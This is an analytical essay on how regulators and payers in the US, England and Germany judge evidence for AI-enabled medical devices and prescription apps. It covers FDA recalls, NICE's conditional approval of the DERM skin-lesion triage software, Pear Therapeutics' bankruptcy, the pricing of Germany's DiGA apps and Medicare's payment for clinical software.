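Recalls after authorization are another way to judge the system. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

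Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push public companies to launch too quickly.

Hardware may be a simpler explanation. Large public companies make many of the scanners and other machines that contain AI, and machines can break in ways that software can't. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, clearance year and type of company, but not for hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accounted for hardware. Among the 903 devices in Windecker's audit, makers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined hardware and software and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

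Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. Most of this difference disappeared after they adjusted for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. These data therefore can't show whether clinical studies prevent recalls, though they may well prevent some.

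Recalls are also a poor measure of whether software is good enough to replace a clinician. A maker recalls a product when it discovers a defect, such as flipped images or lost data. Software that works as designed but prescribes slightly worse than a doctor has no defect to discover. A maker that looks harder for problems may also recall its products more often.

Reports of harm are similarly incomplete. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports to the FDA about 36 of the 691 devices they studied, including 30 injuries and one death. They warn that such reports may leave out wrong diagnoses. If software misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and may never connect the delay with the software.

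### When accuracy is enough

Defenders of the current system can reply that most of these devices don't need outcome trials, since many measure something or speed up routine work. THINQ, a device in Lin's audit, analyses brain images. Its maker compared the results with images labelled by experts and checked that repeated scans gave consistent answers. If doctors already know what to do with the measurement, those are the right tests. It would be wasteful to follow thousands of patients for years to learn whether a more convenient way of getting the same measurement helps them.

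This is a good answer for much of radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices in Abulibdeh's audit but only three of the 34 trials. Outside radiology, 31 of 298 devices, or about 10%, had registered trials. The overall figure of 2.5% is therefore low partly because so many of the devices are imaging tools and partly because evidence is generally lacking. The audit also didn't include a comparison with devices that don't use AI, which often have little clinical evidence too.

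The argument is weaker when the software replaces a clinician's judgement. Suppose 100 people have an eye disease, ten of them severely. A clinician and a program each find 90 cases, so both have a sensitivity of 90%. The clinician misses ten mild cases, while the program misses five mild ones and five severe ones. Many more people would then lose their sight with the program than with the clinician, even though the two have the same sensitivity.

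Removing the clinician also removes a check on the software's mistakes. Suppose a program makes 10,000 dose recommendations and 200 are dangerous. If clinicians catch 180, a study of the program used with clinicians will show only the 20 that reach patients. If a payer then removes the clinicians, all 200 will reach patients. A study of the program on its own would have shown all 200, so the payer needs to know which kind of study the maker did.

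Some tasks have no correct answer to measure accuracy against. Two good doctors may choose different blood pressure drugs for the same patient, and whether either choice was right depends on side effects, whether the patient takes the pills and what the doctor does next. A program could agree with a panel of experts on every decision and still do worse over a year because its patients stop taking their medicine, which only a study that follows patients can detect.

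The audits don't show how many authorized products are in this position. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't record how autonomous each device was, so a payer can't use their figures to judge whether software meant to replace clinicians has better evidence than the rest. It might, since a new autonomous use should require a De Novo application.

They propose stricter evidence in three stages. Makers would test a device on varied past data before clearance, study at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and afterwards run an outcome trial with at least 2,000. This would be a large improvement for many products, but 2,000 patients would be too few for some. At the average risk in the pooled blood pressure trials, software that left blood pressure 5 mm Hg higher than a clinician did would cause about three extra major cardiovascular events a year in a group of 1,000. Chance alone could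 shift the difference between two groups of that size by about 14 events in either direction. For such software, a trial that carefully measures blood pressure and side effects would be more informative than a 2,000-patient outcome trial.

A payer doesn't need a new trial for every update, and makers are right that they can't run one each time, because the version under test may be obsolete before the trial ends. One trial comparing the software with clinicians' care can establish how patients do with a version of known accuracy. Later versions can qualify by passing fixed tests under a change plan, as long as the software does the same job in the same way. If the maker switches to a different underlying model, the trial is weaker evidence for the new version, because the new model may get the same score but make different mistakes.

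## How NICE judges digital and AI products in England

NICE advises England's whole health service on whether a device is worth buying. In the United States, each payer works that out for itself after the FDA authorizes the device. NICE set out the evidence it expects for software in its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018). In 2022 it revised the framework to cover AI, including software that keeps changing as it learns from new data.

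### Evidence for each kind of product

NICE sorts products into three tiers by what they do and how much harm a failure could cause. Only tier C products need a study of whether they work.

| Tier | What the product does | Example | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves staff time or money | Staff scheduling | None |
| B | Helps people communicate, keep diaries or live healthily | Mood diary | None |
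| C: informs | Records data for a clinician to review later | Blood pressure log sent to a clinic | Real-world evaluation or accuracy study |
| C: drives | Guides the next test or treatment | Software that sorts referrals by symptoms | At least one good study, which may measure only accuracy |
| C: diagnoses | Prompts immediate action on a diagnosis | Scan analysis for acute stroke | At least one good study of accuracy or agreement with current tests |
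| C: treats | Delivers therapy | App that rouses a sleeper whose breathing stops | At least one good study of the treatment's effects, preferably randomised |

In every tier, NICE also wants a successful UK pilot, a plan for tracking performance and an estimate of the effect on the buyer's budget. If the cost is large for that buyer, the company should add a cost-effectiveness analysis. NICE suggests that buyers first run AI in "silent mode", where the software processes local patients' data but nobody acts on the results.

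NICE's standard for treatments is fairly demanding. The comparator should be an option that NHS patients get, such as a commonly used treatment, so a trial against a waiting list usually wouldn't be enough. The standard for diagnosis is lower, but NICE warns that accuracy alone doesn't show that a test helps patients, so the company may have to link its accuracy results to other studies of what happens to patients after diagnosis.

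These groups don't separate software that replaces a clinician from software that assists one. A program that discharges patients by itself and a program that only reorders a doctor's list can both count as driving care. A separate NICE standard covers human oversight. Under it, the company states how much oversight its product needs, and the amount should match the risk. A buyer who intends to remove the clinician therefore has to ask for more than the group's minimum.

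The framework is also voluntary, so NHS buyers can ignore it, and they can buy products that NICE has never evaluated. Products still have to comply with device and data protection law, and they may have to pass NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data security, compatibility with other NHS systems and ease of use. A product can meet all of these criteria without evidence that its patients do as well as patients treated by a clinician.

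NICE offers a shorter list of 16 of its 21 standards for products entering NHS programmes that gather evidence. The five it leaves out include proof of effectiveness, real-world results and both analyses of value for money. Leaving these out is reasonable for a product about to enter a study, but a company could easily overstate to a buyer what meeting the shorter list shows.

### Early use and routine use

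NICE also evaluates selected products itself, mainly by two routes. Routine-use assessment is for products with enough evidence to support a lasting decision. If the committee is satisfied, the product should become available across the NHS. Early-use assessment, which NICE launched in 2022 as "early value assessment", is for promising products that might relieve a serious shortage but have limited evidence. NICE used this route for the depression decisions described earlier.

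The early route has a much lower standard. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a product needs only "plausible potential" to meet the need and offer value for money, provided the NHS can manage the risks. Assessors can rely on surrogate outcomes and don't have to appraise every study in full. The process usually takes about six months, according to *NICE's early value assessment* (2025) by Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, whose group at the University of Exeter carries out some of these assessments for NICE.

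The committee can reject the product, restrict it to research, or let the NHS use it while the company collects more evidence, normally for three years. In the last case, the NHS can pay for the product from its core budget but doesn't have to, and the company must find funding for the research. NICE can withdraw its recommendation if the company stops collecting data, a safety problem appears, or the data won't resolve the essential questions.

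NICE is stricter than the FDA's 510(k) route in that it doesn't normally accept evidence about one product as proof that another works, so equivalence to an older product isn't enough. For software that changes often, NICE can also specify the performance a new version must maintain to remain good value. But NICE compares products with established NHS practice, which may one day be software, so quality could still decline gradually from one product to the next.

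In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (November 2026), Harmala, Unwin and colleagues counted 236 digital technologies in 33 NICE evaluations, six of which were unfinished. NICE used the early route for 28 of the 33 (85%). It recommended some or all of the products, either conditionally or for routine use, in 23 of the 27 published evaluations (also 85%).

The second figure is the share of topics with a positive result, not the share of products approved. An average evaluation covers about seven technologies, and a topic counts as positive if NICE accepts at least one. The most common essential gap was evidence of effectiveness, missing in 15 topics (56%). Either nobody had compared the product with standard care or the follow-up was too short. So NICE often lets the NHS use software before anyone knows whether it works as well as the care it might replace.

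### The price of a QALY, gained or lost

For digital products and devices, NICE generally accepts a cost of up to £20,000 per QALY gained. The committee needs an increasingly strong case as the cost rises from £20,000 to £30,000, and a stronger one still above £30,000. The range for technology appraisals, which deal mostly with medicines, rose to £25,000 to £35,000 on 1 April 2026, as *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* records. NICE proposed extending the increase to all its guidance, but when it published its plans, the government had confirmed the increase only for appraisals.

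NICE applies the same range to a product that saves money but provides less health benefit. Software that saves £40,000 for each QALY lost would be good value because the saving is above the range, while software that saves only £15,000 for each QALY lost would not.

This treats gains and losses equally, as Dowie and colleagues wanted, and makes no allowance for people who mind a loss more than they value a gain. It also means that a higher range would make it harder for cheap substitutes to qualify. Software that saves £22,000 per QALY lost is borderline now, but would fall below a range starting at £25,000.

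The rule protects patients only if someone has measured how much health they would lose. NICE can instead compare only costs when its committee is confident that the product is at least as good as current care. If that confidence comes from a small study that found no clear difference, NICE can recommend slightly worse software without counting the health patients would lose.

### Ruling out skin cancer without a clinician

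In May 2025 NICE gave conditional approval to DERM, software from Skin Analytics that can rule out skin cancer without a clinician reading the image. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes how patients are assessed with it. After a GP makes an urgent referral, trained staff photograph the patient's skin with a smartphone and a special lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to do if things change. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

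UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. A 2021 report counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 full-time vacancies. If software could safely remove half of the harmless cases, dermatologists would have far more time for other patients.

NICE chose to compare DERM with a face-to-face appointment and with teledermatology, in which specialists assess the images remotely. Teledermatology is the closer match because DERM would take over part of the specialists' work. Two studies made these comparisons, and the table applies their results to 1,000 urgent referrals, 60 of them with cancer.

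| Study | Who assessed the lesion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | People correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% | 3.6 | 689 |
| DERM-005 | Teledermatology | 97.0% | 71.9% | 1.8 | 676 |
| DERM-003 | DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% | 2.4 | 423 |
| DERM-003 | Face-to-face dermatologist | 93.8% | 77.4% | 3.7 | 728 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the assessor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions it clears. The published percentages and intervals imply that DERM-005 included only about 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and teledermatology missed two. With so few cancers, DERM could be slightly more sensitive than the specialists or could miss up to about ten more of every 100 cancers than they do.

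Neither study tested for equivalence. The committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is a much weaker finding than non-inferiority.

The company also supplied data on a much larger group from NHS services, in which DERM found 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. These results are good, but they come from the seller and don't show how many cancers specialists would have found among the same lesions. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them. If DERM assessed all the rest nationally, each percentage point of sensitivity would change the number of cancers found by about 320 a year.

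The savings are harder to predict because they depend on how many harmless lesions each service clears. The company assumed a specificity of 42% for DERM in its economic model, while estimates for teledermatology ranged from 35% to 84%. DERM would save specialists' time if teledermatology's specificity were 35%, but would send them many extra patients if it were 84%. The committee thought DERM might well be cost-effective compared with face-to-face appointments, but was less sure that it would be compared with a well-established teledermatology service. DERM costs £30 per referral, plus £8.20 when NHS staff review the case.

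Human review would use up some of the savings. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge. Most of those patients probably didn't have cancer, since DERM found at least 96% of the cancers there. But NICE's assessors estimated that a review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would catch about two more cancers per 1,000 referrals. With a specificity of 42%, DERM would discharge about 400 of the 1,000. Reviewing them at the company's price of £17 each would cost about £6,800, or roughly £3,800 per extra cancer found, excluding the appointments that reviewers request.

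DERM may also shift work to non-urgent appointments instead of reducing it. It recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion, so a patient with a painful skin condition might leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis and join the non-urgent queue. A dermatologist would often have diagnosed the condition at the first appointment. A hospital that counted only urgent appointments would record a saving because it would miss the later non-urgent one.

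NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance permits its use for adults within teledermatology services, as long as the company collects the missing evidence. Services must monitor its accuracy, and a clinician must review the results of people with black or brown skin. Only 1% of participants in DERM-005 and none in DERM-003 had black skin. The company's later data showed no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but the numbers were small.

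According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, this extra review affects about 2% to 4% of patients. The company also says it already runs DERM in primary care, a use NICE didn't evaluate.

### How conditional the approvals are

Critics of early approval worry that it becomes permanent regardless of later evidence, because going back is expensive once a clinic has reorganised around software. Lovell and colleagues point out that the NHS probably can't recover what it spends on training and computer systems, and that removing a product may cost even more. They also found no agreed quality standards for the data that companies promise, and no clear penalty for poor data beyond a greater risk of rejection. Drug companies with similar agreements have often failed to deliver what they promised. Public funding for the research has been scarce, with only one round, which supported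 seven projects.

NICE has already relaxed one of DERM's conditions. Its original plan for the missing evidence listed DERM's accuracy compared with teledermatology as essential, and the committee could not recommend routine use without it. In March 2026 NICE moved this comparison to a list of evidence that would be helpful but is not essential. NICE's revised *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) still lists two items as essential: DERM's effect on workload, costs and waiting, and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin.

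NICE describes the existing evidence on the comparison as good but indirect, and it still asks the company to collect accuracy data for both DERM and teledermatology. For a payer considering substitution, the most important question on the list was whether DERM finds as many cancers as the specialists whose work it takes over. But DERM could now win routine approval without a direct demonstration that it does.

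The study designs NICE suggests are also better at measuring workload than missed cancers. The company can compare clinics that use DERM with clinics that don't, or compare the same clinic before and after it adopts DERM. Either design would quickly show whether appointments fell. But a patient whom DERM wrongly discharges usually doesn't get a biopsy, so the mistake stays hidden until somebody diagnoses the cancer. NICE suggests using the national cancer registry, which could reveal many of these cases if researchers wait long enough.

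The argument for early access is that if a product works, patients lose its benefit while they wait for the final trial. Lovell and colleagues accept this, but note that early adoption shifts the financial risk from companies to the NHS, where money spent on a poor product delays other patients' care. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* on DERM records one respondent's argument that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas were waiting on non-urgent pathways. DERM would help those patients only indirectly, by freeing dermatologists' time, and whether it does so is still one of the essential gaps in the evidence.

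Early use produces data, but less than the number of patients suggests. NHS services assessed 85,955 lesions with DERM between April 2020 and November 2023, well before NICE approved it. Only 27,747 of these, about a third, came from hospital services using a recent version and had the final diagnosis needed to calculate sensitivity.

It's too early to say how often products pass their second assessment. Lovell and colleagues reported in 2025 that no company had completed its evidence collection, and they expected the first reassessments in 2026. The first products to go through the process were four digital therapies for children with anxiety or low mood, which NICE conditionally recommended in February 2023. NICE's *Evidence generation recommendations* for them include measuring symptoms, quality of life and how many children stop treatment. Two of the three depression approvals ended early,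 but only because the products were no longer available.

NICE advises buyers negotiating the length of a contract to remember that its recommendation may change. The NHS could keep some clinics on teledermatology alone until the reassessment, as a comparison group for counting missed cancers.

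## Prescription software in the United States and Germany

NICE's early approvals let NHS services buy promising software but don't oblige them to. Germany's public health insurers, by contrast, must pay for any app on a government list when a doctor prescribes it, even if the maker hasn't yet proved that it works. American insurers can refuse to pay for an app even after the FDA has authorized it. Germany and the United States have both applied their rules to digital therapeutics, which are programs that themselves deliver a treatment, such as therapy for addiction or insomnia.

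### The trial behind reSET

Pear Therapeutics, a Boston company founded in 2013, set out to sell software the way drug companies sell branded pills. Its first product, reSET, is a 12-week program that teaches cognitive behavioral therapy skills to people with alcohol or drug problems while a clinician follows their progress on a dashboard. The FDA authorized it in September 2017 through De Novo, the route for new kinds of devices.

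The evidence was a randomized trial, which few authorized AI devices have. Healio (2017) reported that 399 people received standard treatment, either alone or with a desktop version of the program. Among people who used alcohol, cocaine, marijuana or stimulants, 40.3% of those with the program stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of those without it. The data didn't show a benefit for people addicted to opioids.

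Across all 507 people in the trial, the program multiplied the odds of abstinence by 1.62, according to a summary in *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men Who Have Sex With Other Men*. The percentages from the FDA's review imply a larger factor, about 3.2, but the two analyses covered different patients and may have defined abstinence differently.

In a trial described in *Acceptability and effectiveness of a web-based psychosocial intervention among criminal justice involved adults*, the program also replaced about two hours of clinician-led group sessions. But it came with prizes for clean urine tests and completed lessons. Participants in the main trial finished an average of 36.6 of 62 lessons, far more than the REEACT patients did. The prizes may explain much of this completion rate and some of the abstinence. A trial that gave cash to both groups could have helped separate the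 effects of the lessons and the rewards, but it had only 26 participants, and *How effective are remote and/or digital interventions as part of alcohol and drug treatment and recovery support?* rates its risk of bias as high.

### Why Pear went bankrupt

Doctors wrote more than 14,000 prescriptions for Pear Therapeutics' three products in 2021, and patients filled about 51% of them, according to the company. In the first quarter of 2022, doctors wrote 9,200 prescriptions. Patients filled about 57% of these, and payers paid for about half of those filled, at an average price of $1,353, as MedTech Dive (2022) reported. Payers therefore paid for about 28 of every 100 prescriptions written.

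Most of that money came from state Medicaid programmes. In November 2021, Massachusetts became the first state to cover the products for all its Medicaid patients, according to mHealth Spot's *Pear Therapeutics ended 2021 with $4.2M in revenue, expects $22M this year* (2022). Florida's programme also covered reSET. Oklahoma and Michigan only set aside money to buy access to the addiction products, which limited how many people could use them.

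Pear forecast $22 million in revenue for 2022 but took in $12.7 million and made an operating loss of $123.4 million, according to the Stanford business school case *Pear Therapeutics’ Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023). It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Four companies bought its assets for about $6 million, while Pear owed $32 million (Axios, 2023).

Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments he said were effective and saved money, though he also cited bad market conditions. His complaint about insurers had some merit. US payers had no established category for prescription software, so Pear tried billing it as a drug, billing it as a medical service and charging patients directly. Medicare didn't cover it, and private insurers often wait for Medicare to cover a treatment first. Akili, which sold an FDA-authorized video game for children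 with ADHD, had the same problem. Payers reimbursed 3% of its 4,558 prescriptions in 2022, and families paid for 94% themselves, according to AIS Health's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*.

But refusals to pay can't explain the whole loss. Pear's revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $136 million in 2022. Its most optimistic forecast for that year was 60,000 prescriptions at $1,350 each. If patients had filled all of them and payers had covered them all, Pear's revenue would have been $81 million. The company had built its sales force and research programme for a much larger market. Reliable payment might still have saved it by persuading investors to wait for the market to grow.

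Payers also had reasonable doubts about the evidence, particularly for reSET-O, the version for opioid addiction. One Medicaid plan that Tai and colleagues quote objected that follow-up was short and that few studies had tested reSET-O outside a clinic. The plan also cited a 2020 review by ICER, a US institute that assesses the value of treatments. That review found only two uncontrolled studies of reSET-O, both with a high risk of bias.

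Pear's later research didn't fully resolve these doubts. *Evaluation of real‐world outcomes associated with use of a prescription digital therapeutic* (Xiong, Braun and colleagues, 2022) analysed 602 reSET patients but had no comparison group, and most of the researchers worked for Pear. The company also reported fewer hospital stays and emergency visits among 901 reSET-O patients. People who fill a prescription for an app and use it may be more committed to treatment than other patients, so it would take a randomised trial to show that the app caused the reductions.

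The $1,353 price made those doubts matter more. Pear told New Mexico legislators in 2022 that there weren't enough therapists to meet demand, but it sold reSET as an addition to outpatient treatment, so a payer still had to pay for the counsellor. The app would save money only if it prevented enough relapses and hospital stays to offset its price. Some payers were willing to accept that risk if Pear shared it. In 2021 Prime Therapeutics, which manages drug benefits for insurers, signed a contract that tied payment to outcomes such as hospital costs, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

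Pear most likely failed because it had enough evidence to satisfy the FDA but not enough to show payers a saving, and because its costs were too high for it to survive while it looked for more. A company with lower costs and the same trial might have lasted longer, but payers would have refused it too.

### Medicare's codes for digital mental health treatment

Medicare began paying for some of this software in January 2025, through three billing codes. Noridian's *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments* (2025), a guide by one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, explains what they cover:

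| Code | What Medicare pays the clinician for |
|---|---|
| G0552 | Supplying the software and teaching the patient to use it, once per course of treatment |
| G0553 | The first 20 minutes each month spent managing the treatment |
| G0554 | Each further 20 minutes that month |

Medicare pays for the software only if the FDA has authorized it and the patient has a mental health diagnosis. The clinician must also buy the software and use it as part of ongoing treatment under a care plan (DLA Piper, 2025). These conditions make it hard for the software to replace a therapist, because a clinician must already be treating the patient, and Medicare pays for the clinician's extra time as well. Medicare requires no evidence of effectiveness beyond what the FDA requires.

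Few clinicians have used the codes. Healthcare Brew's *Data shows growing use of new Medicare codes for digital therapeutics* (2025) reports that Komodo Health, an analytics firm with data on more than 330 million patients, found claims for 99 patients and 184 visits in the first quarter of 2025. Visits rose from 48 in January to 85 in March.

The way Medicare sets the price discourages clinicians. Medicare has no national rate for G0552, so each regional contractor decides what to pay. A psychologist might spend $500 on a program without knowing whether Medicare will reimburse $600 or $300. Carrie Nixon, a lawyer quoted by HealthLeaders, says that many software companies don't know how to approach the contractors to get a price. Psychologists and social workers also aren't used to prescribing.

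For 2026, CMS extended the codes to software for ADHD. Makers want more, because Medicare still has no benefit that would let patients fill a prescription for software as they would for a drug. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobby group, says Congress would have to change the law to create one. David Cooper, who heads the professional group Therapists in Tech, asked Healthcare Brew why a company would do the extra work of getting FDA clearance without an equivalent reward. If payers don't distinguish between tested and untested software, makers have good reason to skip the trials and sell wellness apps.

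In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the economist Richard Frank proposes that payers pay separately for sessions with an approved chatbot after the patient has seen a clinician, at a fraction of the clinician's price. This would let chatbot sessions replace sessions with a clinician, which Medicare's codes don't. The payer's saving would be obvious, but someone else would have to measure any loss of quality.

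### Germany's prescription apps

A 2019 law made apps part of the standard benefits of Germany's statutory health insurance. A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe any listed app, or a patient with the right diagnosis can ask the insurer for it directly. The federal device regulator, BfArM, has three months to decide whether to list an app after the application is submitted. It checks data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and whether the app has a "positive care effect". An app can meet this last requirement through a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients get or manage their care, without having to be as good as a therapist.

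A maker without proof of this effect can apply for a provisional listing, unless the app is in a higher risk class. The maker then has 12 months to provide the proof, or 24 with an extension, and insurers have to pay for the app in the meantime.

During the first year, the maker largely sets its own price. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but negotiations can't start until the provisional period ends. Insurers therefore often keep paying the maker's price and claim back the difference later. If the app fails, they can usually reclaim everything they paid after the first year but nothing from the first year. Price ceilings apply to some widely used apps, but apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt.

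GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory insurers, counted 74 apps listed between 2020 and the end of 2025. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they were listed.

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps | Average maker's price | Average negotiated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 | €564 | €228 |
| Permanent after a provisional listing | 34 | €539 | €227 |
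| Still provisional | 10 | €603 | None yet |
| Removed | 16 | €500 | Almost always €0 |

Of the 50 provisional apps with a final result, 34 passed and 16 failed. One in five of those that passed were approved for a narrower use than the maker first wanted. BfArM has therefore been willing to reject apps, though slowly. The provisional period averaged 20 months, and in 2025 more apps left the list than joined it.

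Patients activated about 695,000 prescriptions in 2025, 63% more than the year before, and insurers spent €171 million on them. Total spending since 2020 reached €401 million. Patients activated 82% of the apps they were prescribed or granted, compared with just over half for Pear's products, probably because they knew their insurer would pay.

### What it cost to pay before proof

The insurers' association wants to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. Its figures support the pricing change much better than they support abolishing provisional listing. In the first year of listing, insurers spent about €7.5 million on apps that BfArM later removed, less than 2% of all spending. High initial prices cost them far more. Insurers paid about €56 million above the average negotiated price during apps' first years, which they can't reclaim, and another €63 million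 above that price in later months, which makers are supposed to return.

Some makers can't repay the money they owe insurers. Nine had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, and more than €25 million in claims over removed apps is at risk. The worst case is sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine that cost €690. BfArM found no proof of benefit and removed it from the list in 2024, after two years. The maker sued, and a judge ordered BfArM to restore the listing while the case continued. Insurers then had to keep paying the full price until another court decision ended the listing in January 2026. By then the maker was insolvent, and the insurers may lose more than €10 million.

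Guaranteed payment also rewards makers for finding more users. The weight-loss app Oviva Direkt accounted for 44% of all activations in 2025. The insurers' association blames aggressive marketing, which German law allows for apps but not for prescription drugs. A patient can fill in a short online questionnaire and get a certificate from a doctor on a video call, without involving their own doctor. The association has an interest in paying for fewer apps, and obesity is common enough to explain some of the demand. But prescriptions don't include a diagnosis, and insurers aren't allowed to ask for one, so nobody can tell from the billing data how many users needed the app.

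The makers' associations dispute this account. BVMed, which represents device companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and suggests discussing whether the requirements on makers are sometimes opaque or too strict. High initial prices can help a small company pay for the trial it needs, which is a reasonable use of public money if the trial is good. The insurers' association argues, however, that members' contributions shouldn't subsidise an industry.

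### How good the German trials are

The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), published by the app makers' own association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (SVDGV), points out that every permanently listed app has a randomised trial behind it. This is a far better record than that of AI devices authorised by the FDA. But SVDGV (2025) asked insurers to delete a chapter on the evidence from their previous annual report, arguing that judging evidence is BfArM's job.

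An independent review raised doubts about whether the trial results apply to ordinary patients. One reviewer, Peter Kolominsky-Rabas, said that if the results can't be generalised, the measured effectiveness is seriously in question, according to a press release on the German science news service idw. Insurers' own analyses add to this concern because they found that a relevant share of users had a different illness from the one the app treats, had a condition that made the app unsuitable, or were still waiting for a firm diagnosis.

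The choice of comparator is another weakness in the evidence for a payer that wants to replace clinical care with software. Deprexis has had a permanent listing in Germany from the start, although most of the comparative studies that NICE considered for it and similar products compared them with a waiting list or usual care. German billing data don't show whether patients use the apps alongside therapy, while they wait for it or instead of it, so insurers don't know which comparison matters most.

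Patients also usually know whether they have been given an app, and many trials rely on patients' own symptom ratings, which hope alone can improve. A trial can reduce this problem with a placebo app that looks like treatment but leaves out the active part. When the drug company Novartis tested Pear's schizophrenia program this way in 112 people, it found no difference between the two apps on any measure, although Pear's chief executive blamed irregularities in the trial.

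Dropout can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose 100 people get an app and 40 stop answering the researchers' questions. If those who stay improve by an average of 5 points and those who leave improve by 1, the true average is 3.4 points, but researchers who count only the people who stay will report 5. They can estimate the missing results, but the estimate depends on what they assume about the people who left.

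### Whether better evidence earns a better price

An app needs proof of benefit to stay on the German list, but that proof seems to have little effect on what insurers pay. The negotiated price averages €228 for apps that had proof from the start and €227 for apps that produced it later. Almost all negotiated prices for permanently listed apps lie between €185 and €260 for about 90 days of use, whether the app treats tinnitus, depression or multiple sclerosis. The price of levidex, once the most expensive app, fell from €2,077 to €248. A maker therefore has good reason to run a trial that BfArM will accept, but little reason to pay for a larger one or to compare its app with a therapist.

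Since January 2026, German law has required negotiated prices for prescription apps to include a part that depends on results. Under a draft regulation, makers would report how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. Insurers and makers, who disagree about most other issues, jointly opposed the plan as needless bureaucracy in a letter (Bitkom, BVMed and others, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V*, 2025). Makers wouldn't start sending the data until April 2027, more than a year after the pricing requirement took effect.

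Their objection is sound because the planned data would come only from users. A maker could therefore earn a bonus for recoveries that would have happened anyway, like those of REEACT patients without the software. Rewarding frequent use could be worse, since a maker can increase use with daily reminders that don't help anyone.

The FDA authorized reSET on the basis of Pear's trial, but this didn't oblige any insurer to pay for it. German insurers had to start paying for 60 of 74 apps before their makers had proved a benefit. Germany could fix the most expensive part of its system and keep early access by paying about €227 for new apps from the first day. The 34 apps that later proved a benefit would still have reached patients early, although some makers might not have been able to afford their trials. The German prices also give American payers reason to be wary of Pear's average price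 of $1,353, which was about five times what German insurers now pay for an app backed by a randomised trial.

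## How Medicare pays for clinical software, and what evidence it asks for

Hospitals already run algorithms on the scans and tests that Medicare pays for, so CMS has to decide what the software is worth.

Medicare has paid for ineffective software before. Computer-aided detection, an early kind of mammogram software, marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying clinics extra for using it, whether or not the radiologist acted on the marks, and its use spread. Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) then studied large numbers of mammograms from ordinary practice, and neither group found that the software improved accuracy. One likely reason is that very few women have cancer at any one screening, so almost every mark is a false alarm. If radiologists ignore the marks, the software doesn't help, and if they follow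 them up, they call back more healthy women.

Medicare's fee for a mammogram now includes mammography software, and CMS planned no change to this for 2027 (Palmer, 2026, *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*). A clinic therefore can't earn more by using the software. But if Medicare treats newer mammography AI the same way, a maker whose product finds more cancers won't earn more either.

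### Why an algorithm is hard to price

According to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, CMS designed its outpatient payments around physical resources such as supplies, equipment and staff time. CMS can estimate the price of a cotton swab or the wear on a CT scanner. An algorithm costs a lot to develop, but each additional use costs almost nothing.

Medicare and its regional contractors have sometimes based their rates on what practices pay for the software. These costs vary widely, because some practices pay the vendor for each use while others buy a subscription. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for unlimited use of a program that looks for heart disease on CT scans. Each analysis costs $100 if the hospital runs the program on 1,000 scans a year, but only $10 if it runs it on 10,000. If Medicare sets the fee at $100, a hospital that analyses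 10,000 Medicare patients' scans makes a profit of $900,000 a year, and it can make more by analysing scans that don't need it.

If a vendor charges hospitals each time they use its software, and Medicare bases its fee on what hospitals pay, the vendor can raise its charge from $100 to $150 and expect Medicare's fee to rise too. Hospitals then have little reason to bargain.

CMS can also misjudge the cost of physical devices. In July 2026 it proposed lower fees for remote patient monitoring because it believed poor data on the typical device might have led it to overpay, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

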